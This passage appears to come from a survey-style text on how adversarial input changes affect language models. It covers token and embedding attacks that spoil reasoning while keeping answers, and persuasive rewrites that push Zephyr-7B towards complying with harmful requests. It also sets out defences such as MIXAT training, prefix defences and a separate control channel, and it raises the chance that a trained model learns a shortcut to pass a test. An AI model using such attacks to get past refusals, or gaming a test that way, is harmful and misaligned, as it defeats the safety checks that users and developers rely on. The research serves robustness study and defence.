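OpenAI's transcript has sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite, a correct answer with faulty reasoning. Their reasoning questions were arithmetic word problems from SingleEq and GSM8K and common-sense questions from StrategyQA.

Their models give the answer first and explain it afterwards. The researchers start with questions the model gets right and search for a small change to the input that makes the explanation diverge from the original while the answer stays the same. With L_c for the change in the explanation and L_a for the change in the answer, the search maximises

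L = L_c − λL_a

where λ balances the two according to their lengths.

The changes take two forms. The token version inserts random tokens into the question, equal to 20% of its length, and uses gradients to replace some of them with more disruptive ones. The embedding version slightly shifts the entries of the question's own embeddings, so that each vector still corresponds to the same token. A soft prefix leaves these embeddings unchanged.

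The table shows some of their results, including the most extreme, as shares of the questions each model initially answered correctly. The last column is the share left after subtracting the other two.

| Model and questions | Change | Answer and reasoning correct | Only answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Tokens | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Tokens | 38.5% | 4.0% | 57.5% |
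| DeepSeek-R1-7B, StrategyQA | Embeddings | 10.0% | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SingleEq | Embeddings | 1.9% | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SingleEq | Embeddings | 88.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The search is meant to preserve the answers, but it changed many of them. Small shifts in the embeddings overturned nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers to single-step problems but few of Mistral-7B's. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate on these problems before the shifts (85.0% against 77.6%), so greater accuracy again did not mean greater stability.

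Correct answers with spoiled reasoning were less common, averaging between 4% and 15% of the initially correct questions, depending on the model and the type of change. In one case, Mistral-7B correctly answered that 48 doughnuts in four boxes makes 12 per box. It then explained that each box had four doughnuts, that four times four is 16, and that 16 divided by four is 12. The attack had inserted a word between the digits of 48, which may be why the explanation left that number out.

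The true rate could be considerably lower, because GPT-3.5, which judged whether each explanation was sound, agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time. In the first row of the table, 53.7% of the answers stayed correct. Even if all their explanations were sound, wrongly rejecting a fifth of them would give a measured rate of about 11%, compared with the reported 14.7%. Gradients added little to the effect. Inserting random tokens alone produced a rate of 10.0% in the same setting and made about 41% of the answers wrong.

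Jiang and colleagues had the model answer before explaining, because faulty reasoning written before an answer would often change the answer too. But an explanation written afterwards can't have produced the answer, so a faulty one doesn't show that the model reached its answer by faulty steps. Answering first also made the multi-step problems very hard, and Llama-3-8B solved only 16.1% of GSM8K this way.

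Even with these reservations, the doughnut example shows that a model's explanation can change while its answer stays the same. Similarly, GPT-5 gave wrong explanations for syllogisms it had answered correctly. A robustness test would need to record reasoning to catch these failures, and answers to catch the change from 259 to 42.

### Training on altered inputs

Developers can also try to make a model's answers more stable by changing its weights. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and teaches it to respond properly anyway. Applied to correct answers and soft prefixes, it would solve

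min over θ of the average over x of [ max over P of −log p_θ(correct answer | P, x) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner step finds the prefix that does most damage to the correct answer, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In practice, the two steps alternate. Zaremba and colleagues note that this approach is expensive and that the developer has to know in advance which kinds of attack to include.

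The closest results concern harmful requests, where the desired response is a refusal. *MIXAT* (2025) compares several forms of adversarial training. Continuous adversarial training shifts the embeddings of a harmful request slightly in the direction that makes the model most likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse. This takes less compute than searching for harmful text, but most of the shifted vectors don't correspond to any words. The paper's own method, also called MIXAT, first rewrites the request persuasively in ordinary language and then shifts the rewritten request's embeddings.

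For Zephyr-7B, an open model, the paper reports the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven text attacks succeeded. The table also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
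| Shifted embeddings | 70.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests | 77.5% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| Both combined (MIXAT) | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |

The combination protected the model far better than either part alone, though it made the model refuse more harmless requests. MMLU fell only slightly, which shows that the trained model kept most of its correct answers under normal conditions. The comparison doesn't show whether an attack would change those answers, because all the attacks in it were designed to produce harmful replies.

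After training on shifted embeddings alone, four of the seven text attacks each succeeded on at most 5% of the requests. The other three, which all reword the request, each still succeeded on at least 40%. This training only makes small changes to existing embeddings, while a soft prefix adds whole vectors that can be much longer than real embeddings. Protection against small changes therefore may not carry over to soft prefixes.

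A model trained against Chen's prefixes could learn to favour "valid" whenever it received unfamiliar vectors, if the training included only prefixes that push towards "invalid". It would then pass Chen's main test without judging arguments any better. Including prefixes that push in both directions would make this shortcut less useful. Training could also teach the model to ignore all soft prefixes, which would make it harder to adapt by prompt tuning, since helpful and harmful prefixes are the same kind of input.

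Other researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and put their own trained prefix before each request. According to *MIXAT*, such prefixes work against direct harmful requests but are much weaker against more sophisticated attacks. For 90.0% of the requests to an unprotected Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded. The figure was 72.5% or 82.5% with one such defence, PAT, depending on the version, and 100% with another, RPO.

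### A separate channel for control

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the model's structure as well as its training. Ordinary language models receive instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens, so data can act as an instruction. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model, Mancelle-3B, with a second input that describes features of the text it should write next. A separate encoder processes this description. The main network can read the encoder's output at each step, but nothing in the text can change that output.

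They measured how well this channel kept a chosen concept in the model's replies, using a language model to score the concept's presence from 0 to 2. The attacker appended four soft vectors to each request and trained them to make the model leave the concept out. This is close to Chen's method, but the attack targets the content of a reply, and no answer is correct or incorrect.

Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its original score under this attack. It then scored 1.06 and 0.97 with two ways of setting the channel, while none of the ordinary models in the comparison scored above 0.60. When the attacker could use only mixtures of real token embeddings, Mancelle-3B kept 91% and 92%. Two versions of Pythia-2.8B trained to follow similar instructions in their prompts kept only 33% to 42% under the two soft-vector attacks.

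The protection depends on where the attacker can intervene. Mancelle-3B adds a second set of vectors for each token, called value embeddings, inside 14 of its layers. In the main test, Castillo and colleagues derived these from the soft vectors. When they let the attacker train the value embeddings freely, the attack removed most of the concept's effect. Attacks that wrote directly into the network's internal states weakened Mancelle-3B about as much as they weakened the ordinary models.

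For a syllogism, such a channel could hold the rule that only the statements in the marked block count, but not the correct answer, which the model has to work out from the premises. The premises would still arrive in the same stream as the soft prefix, so the prefix could affect how the model interprets them or make a particular answer more likely.
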